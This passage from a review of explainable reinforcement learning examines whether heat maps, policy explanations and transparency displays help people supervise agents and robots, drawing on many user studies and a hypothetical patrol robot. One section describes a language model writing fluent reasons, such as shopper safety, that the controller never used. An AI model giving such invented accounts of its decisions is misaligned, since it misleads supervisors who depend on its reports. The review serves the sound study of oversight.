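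For the rail robot, this criterion would favour the wrong moments. The robot's reward penalises an error in speed more heavily when the image is more varied. If the speed is chosen at random between 0 and 1.5 m/s, the average immediate penalty is about 40% larger at the crowded stall than in a dark aisle at 3 bits. The summary would therefore tend to show crowds and leave out the dark aisles, where a high speed worries the supervisor most. A supervisor should ask for a summary that also includes the fastest passes, the darkest images and every time an operator stepped in.

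### Asking the policy questions

Some interfaces let people choose what to look at. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, built PolicyExplainer, which answers three kinds of question about a trained agent from a decision tree that matches at least 99% of its choices:

- For "why this action?", it displays the conditions on the path through the tree that led to the action.
- For "why not that one?", it finds the most similar situation in which the agent would take the other action, and shows both sets of conditions side by side.
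- For "when does it do this?", it shows the three rules that cover the most situations ending in that action.

The tree chooses among separate actions, so the rail robot's speeds would first have to be grouped into bands such as slow, normal and fast. The supervisor could then ask why the robot went slowly past the stall and learn that there were more than five people in view and the entropy was above 6 bits. "Why not normal?" is harder to answer because the program measures similarity as the distance between lists of numbers. Without rescaling, one extra person would count as much as one extra bit of entropy. The limit of three rules could also leave out rare cases like the dim aisle. Mishra and colleagues excluded tasks with pixel inputs because the problem of finding readable features for them is still unsolved.

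Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning asked questions about a simulated taxi, using both the PolicyExplainer interface and a program that answered in text. They rated PolicyExplainer significantly better on ease of understanding, mental effort and increasing their trust, and all ten preferred it. Three HIV researchers who tried it on a simulated treatment task also found it easier to use than the text version. But the students decided for themselves when they had understood an answer, and nobody checked by asking them to predict the taxi's next move. They took between 40 and 59 seconds per question on average, so this kind of display suits an incident review better than a decision due within 18 seconds.

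xSRL adds risk to the picture. It groups similar situations into the nodes of a graph and links them with arrows for the agent's actions. Each node carries two estimates, one of the reward still to come and one of the risk of breaking a safety rule. For the rail robot, the node for crowded stalls could show the risk of missing a fall at the current speed. Lee's critic estimates only the reward, so the team would have to train a second one that counted missed falls as a cost.

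Shefin and colleagues tested xSRL on 270 people in nine groups of 30. Everyone watched videos of a simulated agent steering around obstacles while an attacker tampered with its actions, with and without a safety mechanism. Each group saw one kind of explanation and one kind of safety mechanism. Participants then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky situation, why it acted as it did and whether it would reach its goal safely.

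| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk at single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph without these estimates | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL, which combines both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The researchers consider their hypothesis confirmed, but adding risk estimates to the graph made no difference for unprotected agents, where a supervisor would need them most. The size of the gain for protected agents is unclear because at least one printed figure must be wrong. The plain graph's listed scores for the three safety mechanisms average 64.5%, not the reported 73.7%. When participants had to say which of two agents was safer, xSRL did not consistently beat the plain graph. For one safety mechanism, 70% chose correctly with xSRL and 83% with the plain graph.

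The graphs also predicted the agents' actions poorly, getting 63% right for an agent that nobody was attacking and only 32% to 34% for the protected agents. Yet participants answered most accurately (81% correct) about an agent whose graph matched only 34% of its actions. They may have relied on the videos or the general pattern of risk. Correct answers about whether a robot will finish its round safely are therefore weak evidence that people know how it chooses each speed.

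### Sentences from a language model

For comparison, Mishra and colleagues used text from a program that lists every condition behind an action. Some participants gave up trying to understand the answers because they were so long. A large language model can write something much shorter, such as "I slowed down to keep the shoppers safe."

That sentence is easy to read and fits the picture and the change in speed. But nothing in the robot's reward concerns safety, and a language model could write the same sentence from the camera image without any information from the controller. Sotomi and colleagues' delivery robot had the same problem. Its explanations ended in a random rerouting phrase.

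*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) studies the use of language models to write such explanations, and its techniques include using a language model to judge them. A model given only the scene and the sentence can assess whether the sentence is plausible. To assess whether it is faithful, the model would also need the controller's inputs and outputs, and the results of changing those inputs.

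A maker can test for this problem by giving the language model a false record, such as one in which the robot sped up from 0.59 to 0.83 m/s at the crowded stall. If the model responds with an equally smooth reason, such as that the way ahead was clear, it is generating reasons to fit whatever speed it is given.

A safer arrangement uses the language model only to word the explanation. Another program first calculates the explanation, for instance from a readable rule, and gives the model the old and new speeds, the change in entropy and any override. The model might then write, "The picture became more varied, so the speed fell from 0.83 to 0.59 m/s." Before the sentence appears, software can check the numbers and the direction of the change against the log, and reject any reason not recorded there, such as the shoppers' safety.

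## Experiments that showed people heat maps of learned agents

Lee's dissertation lists improved operator trust among its contributions. In the journal article, Lee and colleagues write that heat maps let administrators who don't know the network's design understand why the robot chose a speed. Neither text reports showing a heat map to an operator or administrator. Only Lee and colleagues interpret the maps, and both texts leave quantitative evaluation of the explanations to future work.

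This gap is common. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning included a study with people. The experiments most similar to the rail robot's case showed people heat maps of programs that play video games or classify photographs. The heat maps helped more with some of the measured outcomes than with others.

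| Outcome | Matching question for a patrol supervisor | Did heat maps help? |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Is the map clear and useful? | Ratings did not show how well people could use the maps |
| Reported trust | Do you trust the chosen speed? | No difference between three kinds of map in a 2025 study |
| Predicting a decision | Will the robot slow down at the next stall? | A little for image classifiers, not clearly for game players |
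| Understanding the goal | What is the robot trying to do? | Mixed, and no better than guessing in a 2025 study |
| Spotting a faulty agent | Does the robot rely on the wrong thing? | Yes, in a small study where the wrong cue was visible |

### Liking the map and trusting the network

Questionnaires are the easiest of these measures to collect. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that answers about confidence or understanding show only people's opinions. They want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, such as predict what the agent will do or find a fault. They would still collect ratings to check whether people's beliefs match their performance. Someone with a strong but wrong belief about an agent may do worse than someone who saw no explanation.

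Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people moments from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision and asked which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. The heat maps among them came from SARFA, one of the methods in the earlier Atari benchmark.

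| Explanation | Correct goal | Ease of identifying the goal (out of 5) | Understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next move | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although they did little better with it than by guessing. They found the expected rewards hardest to understand but scored second best with them. With heat maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, and only 24% of those were right. A control room supervisor with the same misplaced confidence might not check the video.

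People can also report similar trust in heat maps that differ in usefulness. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed heat maps of an image classifier to 166 graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from one of three methods, Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. The three groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction, but Grad-CAM most improved people's ability to judge what the classifier would get right. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation and do better with it.

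Every group in the study saw maps, so it cannot show whether Grad-CAM raises trust above the level people would have without a map. Kares and colleagues cite a review by Rong and colleagues, in which only about half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation, or with a randomly generated one, found a positive effect on trust.

Selvaraju and colleagues included a test of trust in the original Grad-CAM paper. They showed 54 online workers maps from two image classifiers, one more accurate than the other, for pictures that both had classified correctly. The workers rated how reliable the classifiers seemed relative to each other, on a scale from −2 to +2. They favoured the more accurate classifier with both Guided Backpropagation maps, where it scored 1.00, and Guided Grad-CAM maps, where it scored 1.27.

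This experiment came closer to measuring calibrated trust, because one classifier deserved more trust than the other. But it did not test the plain Grad-CAM maps that the rail robot uses. Both methods it did test later failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, so the workers may have responded partly to how crisp the maps looked.

A robot maker could run a similar test by showing supervisors the same patrol under a sound controller and a deliberately damaged one, then checking whether heat maps increase the difference in how much supervisors trust the two controllers.

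### Predicting the next decision

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell which answer a map explained. They chose photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for one kind, and asked 43 online workers which kind it was for. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation. This test is useful for a classifier that can answer either "horse" or "person", but the rail robot's network has no second answer, so the result gives little evidence about whether a supervisor could read a speed from the map.

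In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict an image classifier's output and showed heat maps to only some of them. According to Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, people who saw the maps predicted better but were still right only about 60% of the time. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that the maps helped people learn some of the features the classifier responded to, but gave them very limited help with new images. They recommended looking beyond explanations of single decisions.

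The more recent study by Kares and colleagues partly supports Grad-CAM. Participants estimated what share of the images in a class the network would classify correctly, and judged which individual images it would get right. Grad-CAM improved these judgments most, but Guided Backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures of map quality, so choosing a map by those scores alone would have meant choosing one that helped people less. Kares and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Colin and colleagues, in which Grad-CAM improved people's predictions for one classifier but not for two others.

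The evidence is weaker for agents that act over time. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants saw either plain screenshots or heat maps that highlighted objects, then predicted what a Pacman agent would do next. The screenshots and heat maps were equally helpful. Participants could match the maps to the game scenes they came from, so difficulty reading the maps does not fully explain the lack of a benefit.

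*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports a more detailed experiment with 124 students who had never taken an AI course. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game, choosing which of four quadrants to attack at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did and any explanation assigned to their group. One group saw only the game and the score. The others also saw heat maps, reward bars or both. Reward bars divide the agent's expected future score by source, such as damaging an enemy fort or harming a friendly one.

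Because the explanation came after each prediction, the experiment tested what people had learned from earlier decisions. Supervisors would get to know a patrol robot in much the same way. However, none of the groups became more accurate over time, and their results depended heavily on the situation:

- At four decision points, at least 75% of the students without explanations predicted correctly, so they hardly needed any.
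- At another, 77% of all students were wrong. They expected the agent to attack a tank because it was weak or threatened a friendly unit, but the agent attacked a fort worth more points.
- At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best.

The students who saw both explanations often struggled to process them. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, even though all students had 12 minutes for the first decision and eight for each later one. Adding a chart to the heat map could therefore make an 18-second decision harder for a supervisor, even if the chart helped during an incident review.

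### Working out what the agent is trying to do

At the end of the session, Anderson and colleagues asked the students to describe how the agent made its decisions, then scored the descriptions against the agent's actual behaviour. Students who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than those who had seen neither (p = 0.005). The difference between everyone who had seen heat maps and everyone who had not was smaller and not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.086). The same comparison for reward bars was significant (p = 0.012).

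The heat maps and reward bars revealed different things. Of the 15 students who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when close to death, 10 had seen heat maps. All eight who noticed that it wrongly expected penalties for harming its friends had seen reward bars. A heat map of the game screen would be unlikely to reveal this fault, because it lies in what the agent had learned to expect.

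The rail robot cannot currently produce useful reward bars because its reward has only one part. If its makers also rewarded it for detecting falls and finishing the round on time, a supervisor could see which of these had led to a higher speed. The makers would have to train the critic to estimate each part separately.

Huber and colleagues tested heat maps on video summaries of agents playing Pacman. Some participants saw moments the agent was likely to encounter, while others saw moments where its choice mattered most, as selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS. Half of the summary types included heat maps. Participants had to describe an agent's strategy and decide which of two agents played better.

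People who saw the important moments did significantly better on both tasks. Adding heat maps made no significant difference in most cases, although some evidence suggested they helped people identify what information the agent used. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), described heat maps as inadequate for this purpose and tried dividing up the expected reward instead. For a patrol robot, the choice of clips may therefore matter more than whether they include heat maps.

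The experiment by Towers and colleagues was harder because people had to name the agent's goal from one moment. For each of the four goals, the most common answer from people shown heat maps was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, participants answered 37 times out of 100 that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people considered important for each goal differed from those that mattered to the network. Participants probably saw a highlighted object and inferred the goal that would make it important to a human player.

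The same heat map method had done well in an earlier test with people. *Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced SARFA, included a study in which people solved chess puzzles with the help of heat maps, and concluded that SARFA's maps are easier for people to interpret than those of earlier methods. This is compatible with the Ms. Pacman result. A map that marks the important pieces can help a chess player, who already knows the goal is to win, find a good move, whereas people in the Ms. Pacman study also had to work out the goal.

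The 22.5% should be interpreted cautiously. The maps explained only the next move, and some participants said the instructions or explanations confused them. Towers and colleagues included no attention checks partway through and no group without an explanation, though Gyevnar and Towers recommend such a group in any study of this kind. Even so, a heat map that leaves people guessing about the goal is poor support for the claim that administrators will understand the robot's reasons.

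A version of this test for the rail robot would use two controllers, one trained to match speed to image entropy and the other to slow down for people. Supervisors would see a heat map and the robot's speed, and say which controller produced them. If they got about half of the answers right, the map would not be helping them tell whether the robot responds to image entropy or to people, which is the fact that matters most when a crowd thins out or the lights fail.

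### Spotting an agent that relies on the wrong cue

The best result for heat maps comes from a deliberately flawed agent. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) added a few coloured pixels to the top of the screen in several Atari games. The pixels showed one agent the move that a strong player would choose, but they were random for another agent, which had to learn from the game itself. Both agents played well enough that the researchers could not tell them apart by watching.

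Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of the two agents playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with heat maps and answered again.

| Answer | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| The sound agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| The agent that relied on the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students also said that the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels. People could not have found this fault from the agent's behaviour, and the agent would fail once the hints disappeared. A patrol robot could learn a similar shortcut. If a red sign hung over every crowded stretch of the simulated warehouse, the network might slow down for the sign and then speed past crowds in a hall without one.

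The size of the benefit is less certain. The increase from 35.5% to 58.1% is a gain of seven students, from 11 to 18 of 31. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the gain may have come from watching the agents a second time, or from being asked the same question again after seeing new information. The other 13 students still did not pick the sound agent, although the maps highlighted the wrong cue.

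The fault was also unusually well suited to a heat map. It lay in one small part of the screen, and anyone could see that coloured dots at the edge were irrelevant to hitting a ball. The rail robot's tendency to speed up in the dark has no such location, so a heat map would show a supervisor no suspicious patch.

### From a game to a control room

Heat maps could be more or less useful to supervisors than to these participants. Supervisors know the building, so they may recognise that a highlighted poster has hung there for years and should not affect the robot's speed. But they also have firm ideas about what a patrol robot ought to do, and may read these into the map. The wrong answers in the Ms. Pacman study suggest that people supply their own reasons for an agent's behaviour, and familiarity with the building could make those reasons more convincing.

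The experiments also differ from control room work in how long people must pay attention. The median participant in the Ms. Pacman study finished in 14 minutes, and Anderson and colleagues' sessions lasted two hours, with every decision point announced in advance. A control room operator may watch several screens for hours with no signal when the heat map becomes important. None of these experiments tested whether people keep looking at the maps after the novelty wears off.

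Faults are also much rarer in a control room than in the Breakout study, where one of the two agents was always flawed. Suppose one in 200 of the patrol robot's accelerations is a mistake, and a supervisor using heat maps catches 80% of the mistakes but wrongly objects to 10% of the sound decisions. In 2,000 accelerations, the supervisor would correctly stop the robot eight times and needlessly stop it 199 times, so only about one stop in 26 would be justified. The same skill would be much more useful for checking a controller before installation, when an engineer can include as many suspicious cases as needed.

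The rail robot's continuous speed also makes it harder to test whether people can predict its behavior. Gyevnar and Towers point out that it is difficult to ask people for an agent's next action when there are too many possible actions to list, and suggest offering a selection. An experimenter could pause a recorded patrol and ask whether the robot would be slower, faster or at about the same speed five seconds later. But speed often stays steady. If it did at 85 of 100 pauses, someone who always answered "the same" would score 85% without understanding anything. The experimenter should therefore choose pauses so that each of the three outcomes occurs equally often, which would reduce that score to 33%.

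Lee's team could run such a test with recordings from its laboratory rail and the operators of the market installation. A market may have only a few operators, so each would need to judge many clips. Some clips would show only the video and speed, some would add the correct heat map, and some would add a heat map from a different moment. The mismatched maps would help show whether any benefit came from the information in the map or just from having something to look at. Showing the three kinds of clip in random order would avoid the problem in the Breakout study, where the heat maps always came second.

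The operators should also judge controllers with known faults, such as a network that has learned to slow down for a red sign and one that speeds up when the lights in an aisle fail. The existing experiments suggest that heat maps would help more with the first fault than with the second. The team should report the two results separately, since an average could hide a complete failure on the second fault, which worries supervisors more.

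## Experiments with people supervising robots

Participants in the heat map experiments mostly watched an agent and answered questions about it. A supervisor also has to act, by letting the robot proceed or overriding it. Researchers have studied this choice using simulated scouting robots, unmanned vehicles and a robot that guides people out of a building during a fire alarm. Most of the explanations in these studies were sentences or charts, and none concerned a patrol robot's speed.

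### Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Bhaskara's (2017) review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, describes one in which people rate statements such as "The system is deceptive" from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). A modified version has separate items for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The modified version would suit the rail robot, whose supervisor may have good reason to trust its video but little to trust its choice of speed.

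To measure reliance, researchers need to record how often people accept right decisions and how often they reject wrong ones, because a single rate of agreement mixes the two. Suppose two groups of supervisors each judge 100 speed changes, 10 of them wrong, and each group overrides 10. Both groups have a 90% agreement rate, even if one corrected all 10 wrong decisions and the other spoiled 10 right ones.

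| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions overridden | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Right decisions overridden | 9 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Good outcomes | 89 | 92 |
| Errors let through | 2 | 8 |
| Reported trust | Lower | Higher |

A study that reported only trust and good outcomes would favour whatever explanation group 2 received, even though group 2 let through four times as many errors. Which group did better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an error let through does harm M and a needless override does harm S, the total harm is 2M + 9S for group 1 and 8M for group 2. Group 1 therefore did better if M is more than 1.5 times S, as it would be if the robot had sped past a smouldering pallet.

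The threshold rises when errors are rare. With one wrong decision in 200, as in the earlier control room example, and the same override rates, an error let through would have to be about 33 times as harmful as a needless override for group 1 to do better. A missed fire would still justify group 1's caution, but a few missed air readings might not.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell right decisions from wrong ones and how readily they agree. They calculate sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right decisions that people accept, F is the share of wrong ones they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Group 1 scores 2.1. Group 2 scores about 1.7, after the usual small correction for accepting all 90 right decisions. Group 1 is better at telling the decisions apart, and group 2 gets its extra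 good outcomes by agreeing almost every time.

### A scouting robot with a faulty camera

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, measured both trust and reliance. They analysed data from 140 online workers who each completed three simulated missions, searching eight buildings per mission. A robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. The participant then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without the gear was fatal, and the team had to start the search again.

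Half of the robot versions were always right. The others had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so about one in six of their reports was wrong. Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added a confidence level, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or reported what the chemical sensor, camera and microphone had detected.

A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), adds a version that reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. Its other figures match those in the first paper, so the two papers appear to share most of their participants and should not count as separate confirmations. These are the results for the robot with the faulty camera:

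| | Verdict only | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The three-sensor report and the confidence level both helped considerably. The share of advice that people followed did not differ significantly between the groups, but this figure hides what changed. Suppose people followed a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice. Then

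advice followed = (5/6)a + (1/6)b

correct decisions = (5/6)a + (1/6)(1 − b).

Solving these equations gives a of about 78% and b of about 57% for the verdict-only group, and a of about 96% and b of about 28% for the confidence group. People who saw a confidence level appear to have accepted more of the good advice and about half as much of the bad. These estimates are rough because failed missions restarted and some groups may have received more wrong reports than others.

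The two-sensor report failed because it gave people nothing to act on. Even someone who had worked out that the camera was faulty could not tell whether a particular "no gunmen" report was wrong. The microphone provided a check because it could pick up a hostile conversation in a building where the camera had found nobody. A patrol robot's message "no fallen person found" has the same weakness in a dark aisle. A message that the colour image was dark but the thermal camera showed a warm shape on the floor would give the supervisor a reason to stop the robot.

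The trust ratings are harder to interpret. Without explanations, people rated their trust in the faulty robot at 4.31 and in the faultless one at 6.39. With a confidence level, the ratings were 6.15 and 6.18, so they no longer reflected the difference in ability. Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the extra information made it more useful. This is reasonable, since flagging doubtful reports does make a robot more useful. But the questionnaire alone could not distinguish this from overtrust, and only the decisions show that people had become more selective.

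People's own ratings of their understanding are an even weaker measure. People who saw the robot's confidence level felt they understood how it reached its verdict, although the confidence level did not explain this. People who worked with the faultless robot and received no explanation also felt they understood, rating their understanding at 5.82. These ratings may mostly reflect how well the missions went.

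The companion paper also reports that the researchers excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. If some of them left because they found the longer messages tedious, excluding them would make the explanations look better than they were.

### Operators of unmanned vehicles

Other experiments tested the levels of Chen and colleagues' transparency model directly. In Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants directed several unmanned vehicles, and a program recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. The main plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because the program lacked some outside information, such as the commander's intent. Every participant used all three versions of the display, and Bhaskara gives the rates for each.

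| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because five of the plans were right and three were wrong. Someone who accepted every plan would have been correct 62.5% of the time, and people who saw only the plan did little better. Reasons helped people both accept right plans and reject wrong ones, while statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", mainly helped them reject wrong ones. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

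This is the best result for supervisors, because the fuller display helped people catch errors as well as accept good advice. But a program that is wrong in 37.5% of cases keeps people alert, and a patrol robot that was wrong so often would probably not stay in service.

Later studies did not consistently find that more information was better. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues that Bhaskara describes, people guided a convoy while a program suggested route changes. When the program gave a reason, such as dense fog, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When it also showed how old the report was, most of this benefit disappeared. Supervisors of a free-moving robot could face the same difficulty if they learned from a message that a corridor had been reported blocked an hour earlier, because they would have to guess whether the obstacle was still there. Hiding the report's age would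 be worse, so a better design might send the robot to look.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per choice. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle, including any factor it had missed or miscalculated.

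For students who did not see confidence levels, the fuller display raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91% but barely changed rejection of wrong advice, from 72% to 73%. In 100 missions, these students would have made about 87 correct choices instead of 82, but would still have accepted wrong advice about seven times. Their trust also rose. Overall, they became better at telling right advice from wrong, but also more inclined to agree, much like group 2 in the worked example.

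In practice missions without advice, the same students chose correctly 84% of the time and took 14 seconds per correct choice. With advice but few reasons, they chose correctly 82% of the time and took 12 seconds. With the fuller display, they took 11 seconds. The practice missions always came first, so this comparison is not a fair test of the advice, but it suggests that the display did more to save time than to prevent mistakes.

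Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) helps explain when this happens. In that experiment, a fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People may not have examined the reasons closely once they expected the advice to be right. This matters for patrol robots because their supervisors may see hundreds of sensible speed changes before a bad one.

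Most of these participants were not professional operators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 professional ship navigators, who interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. According to van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. Navigators resemble patrol supervisors in that they already know what a safe course looks like.

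### Explaining a robot's actions and failures

A robot can also explain its actions as it performs them. In 2019, Mark Edmonds and colleagues showed about 150 people videos of a robot opening medicine bottles. The explanations included live displays of the robot's planned steps and the forces on its gripper, and a written summary. The live displays raised trust more than the summary did. However, the parts of the software that produced the most trusted explanations were not necessarily the ones that contributed most to opening the bottles. A manufacturer that used trust ratings to decide what its dashboard displays could therefore choose a part that contributes less to the robot's performance.

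In 2021, Devleena Das and colleagues tested whether a robot's explanations of its failures helped people without robotics training identify what had gone wrong and how to fix it. The robot picked up and moved household objects. People did best when the explanation described the context of the failure and what the robot had already done. For a patrol supervisor, "navigation failed" would be less helpful than "I tried the side entrance, but I could not reach the loading bay because a pallet blocks the door."

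### Following a robot during a fire alarm

The strongest evidence of overtrust inside a building comes from a Georgia Tech experiment that Robinette and colleagues reported in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016). They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the purpose of the study. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room. For some, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

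The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by. Georgia Tech reports that all the volunteers followed it, no matter how badly it had guided them before. Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) gives a more exact count of 26 people who followed the robot, two who never left the room and two who were removed from the study.

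Half of the 26 participants had seen the robot perform badly minutes earlier. None of those 13 refused to follow it, but with so few people, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 20%. A later experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), tested 112 people under various conditions and found that about 95% followed the robot, so the basic result seems reliable.

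It is less certain that these people trusted the robot too much. Smoke filled the hallway they had come in by, which may have made another exit seem sensible. Some told the researchers they had followed the robot because of its label, and the researchers suggest that the robot had become an authority figure. In additional tests, the robot made obvious errors during the emergency itself. People then questioned its directions, but some still followed it towards a dark room that they could see was blocked by furniture, which is clearer evidence of overtrust.

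According to Georgia Tech, people in earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Online experiments like the one with the scouting robot may therefore underestimate how readily people follow a faulty robot during an alarm.

A control room supervisor is away from the smoke and can override the robot, but is also under time pressure during an alarm. When an external alarm sends the rail robot to a site at 1.5 m/s, the supervisor could take its speed as confirmation of a fire. The dashboard should show that the alarm came from another system and that the robot has not yet checked it.

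### What people think of security robots

Studies of autonomous security robots have mostly asked onlookers for their opinions. *Trusting Robocop* (2019), from a research group that includes Joseph Lyons, showed 200 online participants a video of a guard robot that checked visitors and used a non-lethal device on one of them. Women reported more trust in the robot than men did. The study cannot show whose trust was better calibrated, because the video left it unclear whether the robot or the visitor was at fault.

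In a 2021 experiment with 320 people, Lyons and colleagues varied the robot's reliability and what participants learned about its intentions towards people. Reliability affected both how willing participants were to trust the robot and how trustworthy they thought it was, while the stated intentions affected only their judgement of its trustworthiness. A patrol robot's maker can easily add a statement such as "I am here to keep you safe", but a supervisor could not tell from it whether the robot will notice a fall.

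*Trust in the Danger Zone* (2022) paired people with a simulated robot that judged whether urban scenes contained a threat. People trusted its judgement more when it agreed with the danger signs they could see. This is sensible when the signs are reliable, but the robot is most useful when it detects something the supervisor has missed. For example, a supervisor might doubt a correct thermal alarm about a pallet that looks normal on the colour video.

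Participants in these experiments did not supervise a robot or have an override button, so the results provide little evidence about reliance. They are more relevant to how visitors and staff will react when a robot approaches them.

### Reviews and empty explanations

In 2025, Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis combined 90 studies of AI systems and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, a more modest result than the one from the scouting robot. This supports the claim that explanations tend to raise trust, but it does not show whether the systems deserved that trust. Group 2 in the worked example would have contributed to such a correlation while letting through eight of the ten errors.

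In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on how well people and AI perform together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A supervisor who knows that the lights have failed has information the robot lacks, so human judgement is useful in dim aisles, but repeatedly adjusting the speed in ordinary aisles may make the patrol worse.

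Research on operators is more encouraging. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, reviews and meta-analyses indicate that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload. The two sets of findings are compatible, because people can do better with a transparent system than with an opaque one and still do worse than the system alone. The operator studies also tend to use displays designed for a particular decision, while general studies of AI include many explanations that people cannot easily act on.

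Even an explanation without content may raise trust. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people advice from a nutrition program with a real explanation, an explanation that conveyed no information, or no explanation. The empty explanation received similar trust ratings to the real one. Each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, anyone testing a patrol robot's explanations should include an empty one, such as "The speed changed because the controller selected a new speed." If it raises trust as much as the real explanation does, the trust ratings aren't evidence that people used the information.

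### Other grounds for trusting a robot

A supervisor can also judge a robot by its record. In the scouting experiment, people learned after entering each building whether the robot had been right. Those who received no explanation trusted the faultless robot about two points more than the faulty one, so they could tell from the results alone which was better. They still made poor decisions with the faulty robot because they could not tell from its record which individual reports were wrong. A robot's record helps a facility decide whether to use it, or in which aisles, while a good explanation can help a supervisor with a single decision.

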